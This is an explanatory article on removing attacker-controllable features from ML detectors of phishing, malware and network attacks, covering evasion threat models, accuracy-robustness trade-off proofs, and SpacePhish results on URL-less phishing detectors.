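# Detectors that ignore features attackers can easily change: the gain in robustness and the loss in accuracy

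## What does it mean to deny a detector the features an attacker controls?

Software that looks for phishing pages, malware or hostile network traffic often relies on a detector, a classifier trained on labelled examples to mark new items as malicious or benign. The detector works from features, measured properties of the item such as the length of a web address or the age of the domain behind it. Attackers can easily alter some of these properties. A phisher can choose a shorter address in a minute but cannot make a week-old domain five years old. Feature removal is a defence in which the detector is built without the features an attacker is likely to change, so that changing them doesn't help the attacker. It also makes the detector less accurate, because many of those features help to tell malicious items from benign ones.

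### From a web page to a verdict

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, describe a real phishing page that PhishTank, a public register of reported phishing sites, listed as verified in March 2022. The page is hosted on a subdomain of Weebly, a website-building service. Its address is 52 characters long, and most of it is a random-looking string broken up by hyphens.

A detector starts from the raw page, meaning its address and the HTML code from which a browser draws it. A program called a feature extractor turns these into a list of numbers, 57 in this example. Thirty-five concern the address and its domain (length, hyphens, domain age, page rank), and 22 concern the HTML, such as the presence of a login form. The trained model then turns the list into a score. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, treat the score as the estimated probability, between 0 and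 1, that the page is phishing. The detector flags the page if the score exceeds a threshold.

The extractor φ maps a page z to a feature vector x = φ(z), the model computes a score s(x), and the detector flags the page when s(x) > t. If the Weebly page scores 0.80, the detector flags it at a threshold of t = 0.70 but not at t = 0.88.

### Detection, false alarms and the ROC curve

The choice of threshold depends on the detection rate, which is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of benign items that it flags. In an invented test, five phishing pages score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Of ten benign pages, three score 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40, and the other seven score below 0.25.

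| Threshold | Phishing pages flagged | Detection rate | Benign pages flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical one. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Here the phishing page scores higher in 45 of the 50 possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

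Most of the ROC curve is useless for security work. Because attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. If benign items outnumber attacks by 100 to 1, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 detections, yet its ROC curve looks excellent. They advise reading the curve only up to the false-alarm rates that an operator could tolerate.

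Phishing can be rarer still. Dalton and colleagues built test sets in which phishing made up between 0.05% and 5% of pages. They held the detection rate at 90% and measured precision, the share of flagged pages that are phishing. Their best model's precision was 97% on a benchmark with 24% phishing, 54% at 1% phishing and 9% at 0.05%. At 0.05% phishing and 90% detection, a detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.045% to reach even 50% precision.

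Operators therefore tend to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first. For a rate of 1%, they score a collection of benign items and set the threshold above 99% of the scores. This method fails if those items differ from the ones the detector later processes. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing classifiers whose thresholds had been set for a 1% rate on older public mail, and they flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the legitimate messages in a newer collection. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The classifiers still separated phishing from legitimate mail well, but their thresholds were too low for the newer mail. A comparison of two detectors can also mislead if their thresholds produce different false-alarm rates.

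### Evasion attacks

All of these figures apply only if the attacker ignores the detector. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious item after training, so that the detector labels it benign. Corrupting the training data is a separate problem, called poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) describes attackers by what they want, know and can alter.

Attackers differ most in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted model, so testing against one shows the worst case. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and can train a stand-in detector on similar data. A black-box attacker can only submit items and read the results. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker needs some idea of which features matter. For example, adding code that never runs does nothing against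 a malware detector that measures only what a program does when it runs.

Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that phishing costs little and most attempts fail anyway, so a typical phisher will guess at a few commonly used features rather than spend days probing a detector. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who adapts to the specific defence, with white-box knowledge where possible. Both positions are reasonable, since the first describes what a defence is likely to meet in ordinary use, while testing against the stronger attacker shows whether it holds once somebody makes the effort.

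### Editing numbers and editing real things

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes two ways to simulate evasion. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to the feature vector x such that the model labels x + δ benign, subject to constraints on which values may change and by how much. A problem-space attack looks for a sequence of real alterations T to the page, file or traffic z itself, such that the model labels the resulting feature vector φ(T(z)) benign.

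The real alterations must be ones the attacker can carry out, preserve what the item does, look plausible to a human inspector, and survive any clean-up the defender applies before classification. Meeting these conditions usually changes other features too. For instance, code inserted into an app brings along whatever else it needs to run. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η, so an attacker who aimed for x + δ ends up at x + δ + η. The side effects may help or hurt the attacker.

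The gap matters because most feature extractors cannot be inverted, so a given feature vector may not correspond to any real file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a PDF to which an attacker adds an object. The file must grow, so a simulated attack that adds the object and shrinks the file size may describe a file that could not exist. Feature-space tests can also be too lenient. Many limit the total size of the change to the features, but an attacker can pad a program with instructions that do nothing, which changes the features greatly and leaves the malicious function intact.

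Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the matching constraints. A detector that withstands every feature-space attack is therefore safe from problem-space attacks too, provided the researcher chose the constraints correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues object to dismissing feature-space attacks as unrealistic, because someone who has broken into the device running the detector could change the feature values directly. The objection is fair, though such an attacker has already had to do far more than an ordinary phisher.

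### Removal is a different thing from selection

Feature removal means training and running the detector without the features an attacker is expected to change. The score then depends only on φ_K(z), the part of the vector that contains the remaining features, K. If an alteration T does not change that part, so that φ_K(T(z)) = φ_K(z), the score stays the same, however much the attacker knows about the model.

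That guarantee is strong, but it does not cover alterations that change features in K, and real alterations seldom change only one feature. Moving a phishing page to a new address can change the address's length, its hyphens and the age of its domain together. A defender who removed only the length would still face the other changes. Removing features also discards information, which is why Apruzzese and colleagues describe it as a well-known defence that degrades performance.

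Ordinary feature selection also discards features, but it keeps whichever subset predicts best, or predicts nearly as well with less computation, regardless of who can alter the features. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) instead choose features by maximising G(θ) + λS(θ), where θ marks the features to keep. G is the expected performance without an attack. S is the hardness of evasion, measured as the smallest change that gets a malicious item past the detector, averaged over malicious items. For yes-or-no features, the size of that change is the number of features the attacker must flip. The weight λ sets how much security counts, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary selection. Unlike both methods, feature removal drops a changeable feature however well it predicts.

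Ordinary feature selection can even make evasion easier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of spam filters that use a smaller dictionary, which may stay as accurate on unaltered mail but leave the spammer fewer words to disguise. Removing features that attackers can easily change carries a similar risk, because the detector then relies more heavily on the remaining features, including any that the defender wrongly judged hard to change.

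### What makes a feature hard to change

So the defence rests on sorting features correctly, and a feature can resist change for several reasons.

An attack may need a particular feature to work. For example, a malicious PDF that runs embedded JavaScript may stop working if the attacker removes the JavaScript tag. Tong and colleagues call such features conserved.

Changing a feature may take an attacker time or money. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a phisher can alter surface features, such as where a page's links point, within hours or days, but needs weeks to months to build up domain age. According to figures cited in the paper, the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours, and 95% end within 72 hours.

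A protocol may restrict the values an attacker can give a feature. For example, network packets carry a number that identifies their protocol to the receiving machine. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that an attacker cannot freely change this number to evade a classifier, because some values have no protocol assigned to them.

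A feature may also be hard for an attacker to change because someone else controls it. Detectors of network attacks often summarise each connection in both directions, and the victim's server determines how many bytes it sends back. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, regard such backward features as extremely difficult for an attacker to reach. An attacker can still influence them indirectly, since what a server sends back depends partly on what the attacker asks for.

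Researchers sometimes disagree about which features an attacker controls. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) sorts the 82 features of a widely used network dataset into 42 that the attacker controls and 40 that its simulated attacks never change. The 40 include counts of TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) instead classes flag totals from the sender's side as features an attacker can manipulate directly. It also has an intermediate class for statistics that an attacker can shift only by repeating some behaviour over many connections. Each study's robustness figures depend on how it sorts the features, because a simulated attack cannot exploit a feature classed as fixed.

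A feature can also be hard to change but easy to misreport to the extractor, the software that measures it. Some phishing sites use cloaking, which shows a harmless page to visitors that look like security scanners and the real page to victims. The extractor then measures the harmless page, though the phishing page hasn't changed. Allagan and colleagues mention attacks that exploit ambiguities in how the extractor parses a page, but don't test them. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, an attacker with access to the detector's internals makes a 40-character address register as 20 characters. The defence therefore depends on how hard it is to change the number that reaches the model, which can be much easier than changing the property that number represents.

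### Performance lost and performance kept

Whether removing features is worthwhile depends on how much performance the detector loses on clean data and how much better it performs under a stated evasion attack. Clean data is test data in which nobody altered an item to evade the detector under test. The natural measure of the loss is the drop in detection rate from the full detector to the reduced one at the same false-alarm rate. The gain is measured by comparing the two detectors under the same attack. Suppose the full detector catches 95% of phishing pages on clean data and 60% under attack, while the reduced one catches 90% and 88%. Removing the features then lowers the detection rate by 5 percentage points against attackers who do not adapt and raises it by 28 points against those who do.

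Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, since a detector that is more accurate than another without an attack can become less accurate as the attack gets stronger. Measured robustness also depends on which items a study counts. Allagan and colleagues test evasion only on phishing pages that the detector had already caught, which separates resistance to evasion from ordinary error. By that measure, a detector that catches only half of all phishing pages is perfectly robust if it loses none of them to evasion.

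## Must a more robust detector be less accurate?

Dropping a feature cannot make the best possible detector more accurate on clean data, and often makes it less accurate. But when attackers control that feature, the best detector without it can match or beat every detector that uses it. Both statements have short proofs. The size of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness depends on how well the hard-to-change features alone separate malicious from benign items.

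### What a dropped feature costs on clean data

The best possible detector considers all the features of an item and chooses the more probable label. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. Without one of the features, the detector has to give the same label to items that differ only in that feature. This makes it less accurate if malicious was the better label for some of those items and benign for others, but not if the same label was best for all of them.

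*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that no processing of data, including deleting a feature, can lower the Bayes error. The error stays the same only if the processing never merges items whose best labels differ. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) applies the same inequality to website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting. Whatever traffic features the eavesdropper uses, their error cannot be lower than that of the best possible guess from the full packet sequence.

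A trained detector, however, can become more accurate when it loses features that contributed mostly noise, because it learns from limited data. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) discusses the "peaking phenomenon", in which adding features beyond some number raises a trained classifier's error even though the Bayes error cannot rise. The paper also shows that a feature's contribution depends on which features the classifier already has, even when all features are independent and binary.

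The loss in accuracy also has an upper limit. Let ν be the information that the dropped features carry about the label beyond what the remaining features carry. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) proves that dropping them raises the lowest achievable error by at most √(2ν).

### Two signals, one of them easy to fake

Suppose that half of all items are malicious and that a detector reads two yes-or-no signals, r and m. In each class, r is correct for 90% of items and is hard for attackers to change, while m is correct for 97% but is easy to change. Their errors are independent within each class.

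The signals disagree on 12.4% of items. On 9.7% m is right, and on 2.7% r is right, so the best detector follows m whenever they disagree. That amounts to following m always, and it scores 97%. Since r never changes the decision, an engineer who selected features purely for accuracy could drop r at no cost. Dropping m instead costs seven percentage points. (The √(2ν) bound is no help here, since it would allow r alone to err on up to 72% of items, and the true figure is 10%.)

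If every attacker now sets m to benign, the detector that follows m catches none of them, while the one that follows r still catches 90%. The table also includes two detectors that combine the signals.

| The detector flags an item when | Detection rate, clean data | False-alarm rate | Detection rate when attackers set m to benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| m is malicious | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| r is malicious | 90% | 10% | 90% |
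| either is malicious | 99.7% | 12.7% | 90% |
| both are malicious | 87.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

Assuming equal classes simplifies the arithmetic, but it makes r look better than it would in practice. If only 1% of items were malicious, about 92% of the flags raised by r alone would be false alarms.

### Why removal wins when every attacker adapts

From here on, r can stand for any number of hard-to-change features and m for any number of changeable ones. For any detector f that uses both, we can build a detector g that uses only r and flags an item exactly when f would flag it for every possible value of m. If 1 means a flag and 0 a pass, g(r) is the minimum of f(r, m) over all m.

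If attackers can set m freely, f and g catch the same malicious items. When some value of m gets an item past f, the attacker chooses that value and f misses the item. So f catches only the malicious items it would flag at every value of m, and these are exactly the ones g flags.

Nobody alters the benign items. If g flags a benign item, f would flag it for every value of m, including its actual value. So f raises every false alarm that g raises, and perhaps others. Therefore g is at least as good as f against these attackers.

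In the table, if f flags when either signal is malicious, g is the detector that follows r. Both catch 90% of the adapting attackers, but f's false-alarm rate is 12.7% and g's is 10%. If f follows m, then g never flags anything, and neither catches any of the adapting attackers. The argument also works for scores. Replacing each score s(r, m) with its lowest value over m gives a detector that does at least as well under attack as the original at every threshold.

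The proof shows that, under this attack, no detector that uses m can outperform the best detector that doesn't. It does not guarantee that a particular detector will improve when an engineer deletes m and retrains it.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that attackers can change m freely, that changing m does not affect r, and that every attacker adapts. It does not assume that the two signals' errors are independent, although they are in the example.

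If not every attacker can easily change m, f can catch attackers that g misses. For example, if half of the attackers cannot change m, the detector that flags when either signal is malicious catches about 95% of attacks, compared with 90% for r alone, though it still raises more false alarms.

Removing m can look worse or better if changing m also changes r. Suppose that an attacker who sets m to benign cannot avoid making r look malicious, perhaps because the code needed to disguise one property exposes another. The either-signal detector then catches 99.7% of attacks, because an attack whose m is malicious gets caught whether or not the attacker changes m. The detector that uses only r still catches just 90%, because it ignores the signal that caught the rest. If setting m to benign instead pushed r towards benign, as moving a phishing page to an old, compromised domain might, g would lose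 its guarantee and could miss items it catches on clean data.

The third assumption matters most in ordinary use. Attackers who ignore the detector leave m unchanged, and the either-signal detector catches 99.7% of them, while r alone catches 90%. Removing m therefore helps only when enough attackers adapt.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the r-and-m example, the attacker can change one feature completely. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that a similar conflict arises when the attacker can change every feature, but only slightly.

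In this model, each item has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. The other d features are weak, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, where μ is tiny. With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will use that average.

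An attacker who can shift each feature by 2μ, here 0.06, can move every weak feature from one class's bell curve to the other's. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is as reliable as before, since a shift that small cannot turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with error rate e on clean data has an accuracy of at most e × p/(1 − p) under this attack. When p = 95%, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean data can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean data and under attack.

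Robustness and clean accuracy conflict here because some attacked items look exactly like clean items from the other class. An attacked item of class +1 whose strong feature is correct has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1. A clean item of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong has the same profile, so the classifier cannot label both correctly. Clean items with a wrong strong feature make up only 5% of clean data, while attacked items with a correct one make up 95% of attacked data. Favoring the attacked items therefore gains 19 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost.

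A version of this argument holds when only malicious items change, which is the case that matters for security. If attackers give their items the m-values typical of benign items, only r can distinguish the two classes. The detection rate under attack is then at most p/(1 − p) times the false-alarm rate, where p is the accuracy of r in each class. In the r-and-m example, p is 0.9, so the multiplier is 9. A detector restricted to 1% false alarms can catch at most 9% of these attackers, whether or not it uses m. A hard-to-change feature that is right 90% of the time is too weak for a system that can tolerate few false alarms.

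Tsipras and colleagues also tested something close to feature removal. They trained ordinary linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, accuracy on clean images rose and robustness fell. A classifier that used few pixels withstood attacks better than one trained adversarially, that is, on images altered to fool it. The experiment is an imperfect match for security because an attacker could change every pixel by the same amount, and only the weakly correlated ones were worth dropping. In a phishing detector, the features that attackers can easily change may be among those most strongly correlated with the label.

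### Splitting the error in two

A detector can fail under attack because it would have mislabelled the item anyway, or because the attacker pushed a correctly labelled item across the decision boundary. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) show that the error under the worst permitted attack, called the robust error, equals the natural error on clean data plus the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of items that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across.

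In the r-and-m example, the detector that follows m has a natural error of 3% and a boundary error of 97% on malicious items, so it misses all of them under attack. The detector that follows r has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 0%, so it misses 10% with or without an attack. Removing m therefore raises natural error by 7 points and lowers boundary error by 97 points.

The paper's own example shows how strongly accuracy and robustness can conflict. Items lie evenly along a line, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε, which is also the distance an attacker can move an item. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean data, but every item lies within ε of a stripe's edge, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that labels everything positive is wrong on half the clean data, but no attack can change its output, so its error under attack is also 50%,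 lower than the perfect classifier's.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. It minimises one term for accuracy and another that penalises the model if a small change to an item changes the model's output. A setting, λ, controls the balance between the two. In the stripes example, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier, and a λ near zero leads to the one that labels everything positive. The split does not force a trade-off, since it allows a better classifier to lower both errors at once.

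### Classes that lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. If any two items from different classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier can assign each item to the nearest class. An item that an attacker moves by less than ε is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier makes no errors with or without the attack. The model of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition because its bell curves overlap.

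Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes differed by 0.21 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in the literature typically change each pixel by at most 0.031. The other three datasets also had gaps of more than twice the usual attack size, after they removed a few duplicate or very noisy images.

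Trained models still fell well short of what the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the most robust version of TRADES that Yang and colleagues tested gave 84.5% and 48.6%. They blame the training methods, which produced models that fit the training images much better than new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved the results. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it raised one TRADES model's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. So at least some of the accuracy that robust models lose is avoidable. The measured gaps between classes are weaker evidence that all of it is, because a finite dataset can miss very similar images from different classes in the wider population.

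Theoretical results from 2026 are mixed. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. Under certain regularity conditions, the most robust boundary against attacks of size ε lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, so robustness to small attacks requires only a small loss of accuracy. With finite data, however, the guarantee requires a number of samples that grows faster than (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of features. For the 57 features of the phishing detector described earlier and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10^85 samples, ignoring constants.

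*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that, over a certain range of attack sizes, no classifier can learn at both the fastest guaranteed rate on clean data and the fastest guaranteed rate under attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, when the data in each class follow a bell curve, a trade-off remains even with unlimited training data. These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because bell curves overlap however much data there is.

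### Security data: large changes, made by one side

Nearly all of this theory assumes a limit on the size of the attacker's change, which makes sense for images because a person might notice a large one. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that this reason doesn't apply to malware, because the victim never looks at a program's binary content. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) also notes that real attackers often want only false negatives, such as spam that passes for legitimate mail.

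The separation condition therefore has to change. If attackers can alter m freely, two items with the same r are effectively no distance apart, however much their m-values differ. The classes are well separated only if no malicious item shares its r-values with a benign one. In that case a detector can label every item correctly from r alone, and dropping m loses no accuracy on clean data. If the classes overlap in r, and m helps to tell the overlapping items apart, then robustness and accuracy conflict, and no training method will remove the conflict. Security data therefore fit the account of Tsipras and colleagues better than that of Yang and colleagues, except that a changeable feature need not be a weak predictor.

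Gimenez and colleagues define a detector as robust if none of the alterations available to the attacker can turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. If the attacker can change m from any value to any other, a robust detector must give the same verdict for all values of m, which means that it ignores m.

Attackers can easily change some features in only one direction. For instance, they can add imported functions to a program but may be unable to remove them without the source code. A defender can keep such a feature if the detector is monotone, meaning its score never falls when the feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotone detector is robust if attackers can only increase its features. They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features.

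Monotone detectors also lose accuracy. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *More Is Never Less* that these detectors cannot treat benign-looking features as evidence that a program is harmless, because an attacker could add them. Gimenez and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that combines many small decision trees, on 40 features they had chosen as hard to manipulate. Requiring the model to be monotone lowered its AUC from 92.3% to 76.2%. Keeping a feature under this constraint therefore does not necessarily preserve more accuracy than dropping it.

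### Using a feature less instead of ignoring it

Economists have studied a milder response to manipulation. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider someone who estimates a hidden quality q from a number x that the people being assessed can inflate. For example, a search engine judges a website's relevance partly from text that the site's owner can adjust. The estimate is βx plus a constant, so β is the weight on the manipulable data.

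Inflating x gets harder the further it goes, so people inflate it in proportion to the reward β: x = q + kβγ. The term q is a person's quality, k measures how easy the number is to manipulate, and γ is the person's skill at gaming it. If everyone had the same γ, the assessor could subtract the inflation. The harm comes from differences in γ, because a high x might then reflect either quality or skilful gaming.

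Suppose k = 1, q and γ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the constant minimizes the expected squared error. That error is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the loss from using too little of the data, and the second is the loss from gaming.

| Policy | Weight β | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Refit to current data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
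| Assume that nobody games it | 1 | 1.00 |

The best policy gives the data less weight than a naive assessor or repeated refitting would, but more than zero. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely harms the fit but noticeably reduces the incentive to game. If the same logic holds for detectors, a vendor who keeps retraining on the latest attacks may rely too heavily on changeable features.

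This result is compatible with the proof that g is at least as good as f, because the two make different assumptions about how hard manipulation is. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a small weight provokes only a little manipulation. In the proof, an attacker can change m without effort, and so changes it completely if doing so helps at all. The two results converge as k rises, because the best weight approaches zero as manipulation gets easier. At k = 10, the best weight is about 0.16 and gives an error of 0.77, compared with 1 for ignoring the data and 100 for naive use. Underweighting is therefore better suited to features such as domain age, where each further month takes the attacker more effort, than to features an attacker can rewrite in a minute.

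Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, extend the question to many features at once. They study Medicare Advantage, a US programme that pays private insurers more for sicker patients, which encourages insurers to report extra diagnoses. In response, the government has excluded some of the diagnoses most prone to this from its payment formula. Kaur and colleagues show that it is generally not best to choose exclusions only by how easily a diagnosis can be manipulated. Dropping a diagnosis reduces manipulation but can also discard information that no other diagnosis provides. The government could instead keep a predictive group of diagnoses and shrink their weights, particularly if they are all about equally easy to inflate.

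Dropping a feature is better than reducing its weight when a less manipulable substitute is available. In one example, two features have a correlation of 0.98, and the decision-maker is unsure how easily people can manipulate the more predictive one. Keeping both with reduced weights gives a worst-case excess error of 0.24, while keeping only the substitute gives 0.17. For a phishing detector, this suggests checking whether the hard-to-change features already provide most of the information that a changeable feature adds.

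Kaur and colleagues also simulated the insurance programme with 30 diagnoses. Their method kept 25 of them, and its error after manipulation was about 40% lower than when the weights of all 30 were shrunk. It also did better than a proposal to exclude the most heavily inflated groups of diagnoses, even though it kept all six of those groups that occurred in the data. However, the simulated insurers respond exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment tests the method but not whether real insurers would respond that way.

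Another option is to make faking riskier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to this kind of model, so that faking any given feature carries some chance of detection and a penalty. Whether gaming a feature is profitable then depends partly on how often anyone checks it. The idea suits insurers, whom a government can identify and fine. It suits phishers less well, because they are usually anonymous and lose little when a page they set up in minutes is taken down.

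## What happens when a phishing detector ignores the URL?

A phisher can change a page's URL, or web address, in a minute, so a detector that ignores the URL is a natural test of feature removal. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, on clean data, ignoring the URL lowered their best detectors' detection rates by three to five percentage points and increased their false alarms several-fold. It helped against low-effort evasion attacks in only 5 of 18 comparisons, mainly because phishers can change a page's code about as easily as its URL.

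### Eighteen detectors

Apruzzese and colleagues trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three algorithms and three sets of features. The feature sets are the 35 URL features described earlier, the 22 HTML features, and all 57 together. The algorithms are logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and a convolutional neural network, which learns its own combinations of features.

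Their feature extractor gives each property a value between −1 (typical of benign pages) and 1 (typical of phishing), often using a fixed cut-off. For example, it counts an address shorter than 53 characters as benign. The 52-character Weebly address described earlier is already under that cut-off, so its owner would gain nothing on this feature by shortening it.

One dataset, Zenodo, has 2,000 phishing and 2,000 benign pages, sampled from a collection of about 100,000 phishing pages and nearly 4 million benign ones. The other, δPhish, has 1,012 phishing and 5,511 benign pages. The researchers trained each detector on a random 80% of the pages and tested it on the remaining 20%, then repeated this 50 times with new splits.

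### The loss on clean data

Each cell gives the average detection rate, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Dataset and algorithm | All 57 features | URL features only | HTML features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 96% / 2.5% | 95% / 3.7% | 82% / 14.4% |
| Zenodo, random forest | 98% / 0.7% | 98% / 0.7% | 93% / 2.5% |
| Zenodo, neural network | 97% / 1.8% | 96% / 2.1% | 88% / 15.5% |
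| δPhish, logistic regression | 81% / 1.3% | 24% / 1.1% | 74% / 1.8% |
| δPhish, random forest | 97% / 0.1% | 45% / 0.3% | 94% / 0.6% |
| δPhish, neural network | 93% / 0.5% | 55% / 3.7% | 81% / 0.8% |

In all six rows, the HTML-only detector caught fewer phishing pages than the full one and raised more false alarms. At equal false-alarm rates, the loss in detection would be even larger.

The loss in detection depends on the algorithm. Random forests lost 5 points on Zenodo and 3 on δPhish, while logistic regression and the neural network lost between 7 and 14. On Zenodo, the HTML-only versions of those two also flagged about one benign page in seven.

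### Why the two datasets disagree

On Zenodo, the URL features alone did almost as well as all 57 features. On δPhish, with a random forest, they caught fewer than half as many phishing pages as the full set did. How much the HTML appears to add therefore depends on the dataset.

The most likely reason is that the phishers hosted their pages on hacked legitimate websites. δPhish comes from a 2017 detector by Igino Corona and colleagues for finding such pages. Each phishing page shares its host site's domain, so features such as domain age and page rank describe the legitimate site and can't distinguish the phishing page from the site's benign pages.

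Zenodo's URL features may look better than they are. Song, Casas and Meo (2026) warn in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* that many detectors get good results because their data compares long phishing URLs with the short homepage addresses of legitimate sites. A detector can do well on such data just by measuring URL length, and then fail on legitimate pages deeper inside a site.

The lengths of the addresses are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), an extension of the original study, reports 1,500 addresses longer than 54 characters among Zenodo's 4,000 pages and 1,909 among δPhish's 6,523. The counts aren't broken down by class, but δPhish has only 1,012 phishing pages, so at least 897 of its long addresses belong to benign pages. On Zenodo, all 1,500 could belong to phishing pages.

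### Cheap changes to the address and the page

To test robustness, Apruzzese and colleagues took 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught and altered them in ways that need only a few lines of code. They replaced the address with a shortened link, made the page's mix of internal and external links look more ordinary, or did both. The simulated phisher knew roughly which features detectors use but could not query the detector to test whether the changes worked.

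The next table shows the share of these pages that each detector caught, based on the full results that Yuan and colleagues published. Each cell gives the figure for the detector with all 57 features first, then the figure for the HTML-only detector. The figures without an attack differ slightly from those above because they cover only the 100 pages.

| Dataset and algorithm | No attack | Address changed | Page changed | Both changed |
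|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 98% / 80% | 82% / 80% | 95% / 65% | 32% / 64% |
| Zenodo, random forest | 97% / 90% | 98% / 90% | 94% / 88% | 94% / 88% |
| Zenodo, neural network | 97% / 86% | 92% / 88% | 93% / 87% | 94% / 87% |
| δPhish, logistic regression | 86% / 78% | 47% / 78% | 81% / 57% | 36% / 56% |
| δPhish, random forest | 95% / 95% | 90% / 95% | 92% / 84% | 77% / 84% |
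| δPhish, neural network | 95% / 79% | 88% / 80% | 93% / 35% | 84% / 34% |

Shortening the address did not reduce the detection rate of any HTML-only detector, as expected when the URL features are removed. But it reduced the rate of most full detectors only slightly, and they had started from a higher rate. Under this attack, the HTML-only detector had the higher detection rate in only two of the six rows, both on δPhish. In the other four, removing the URL features made detection worse even against the attack it was meant to stop.

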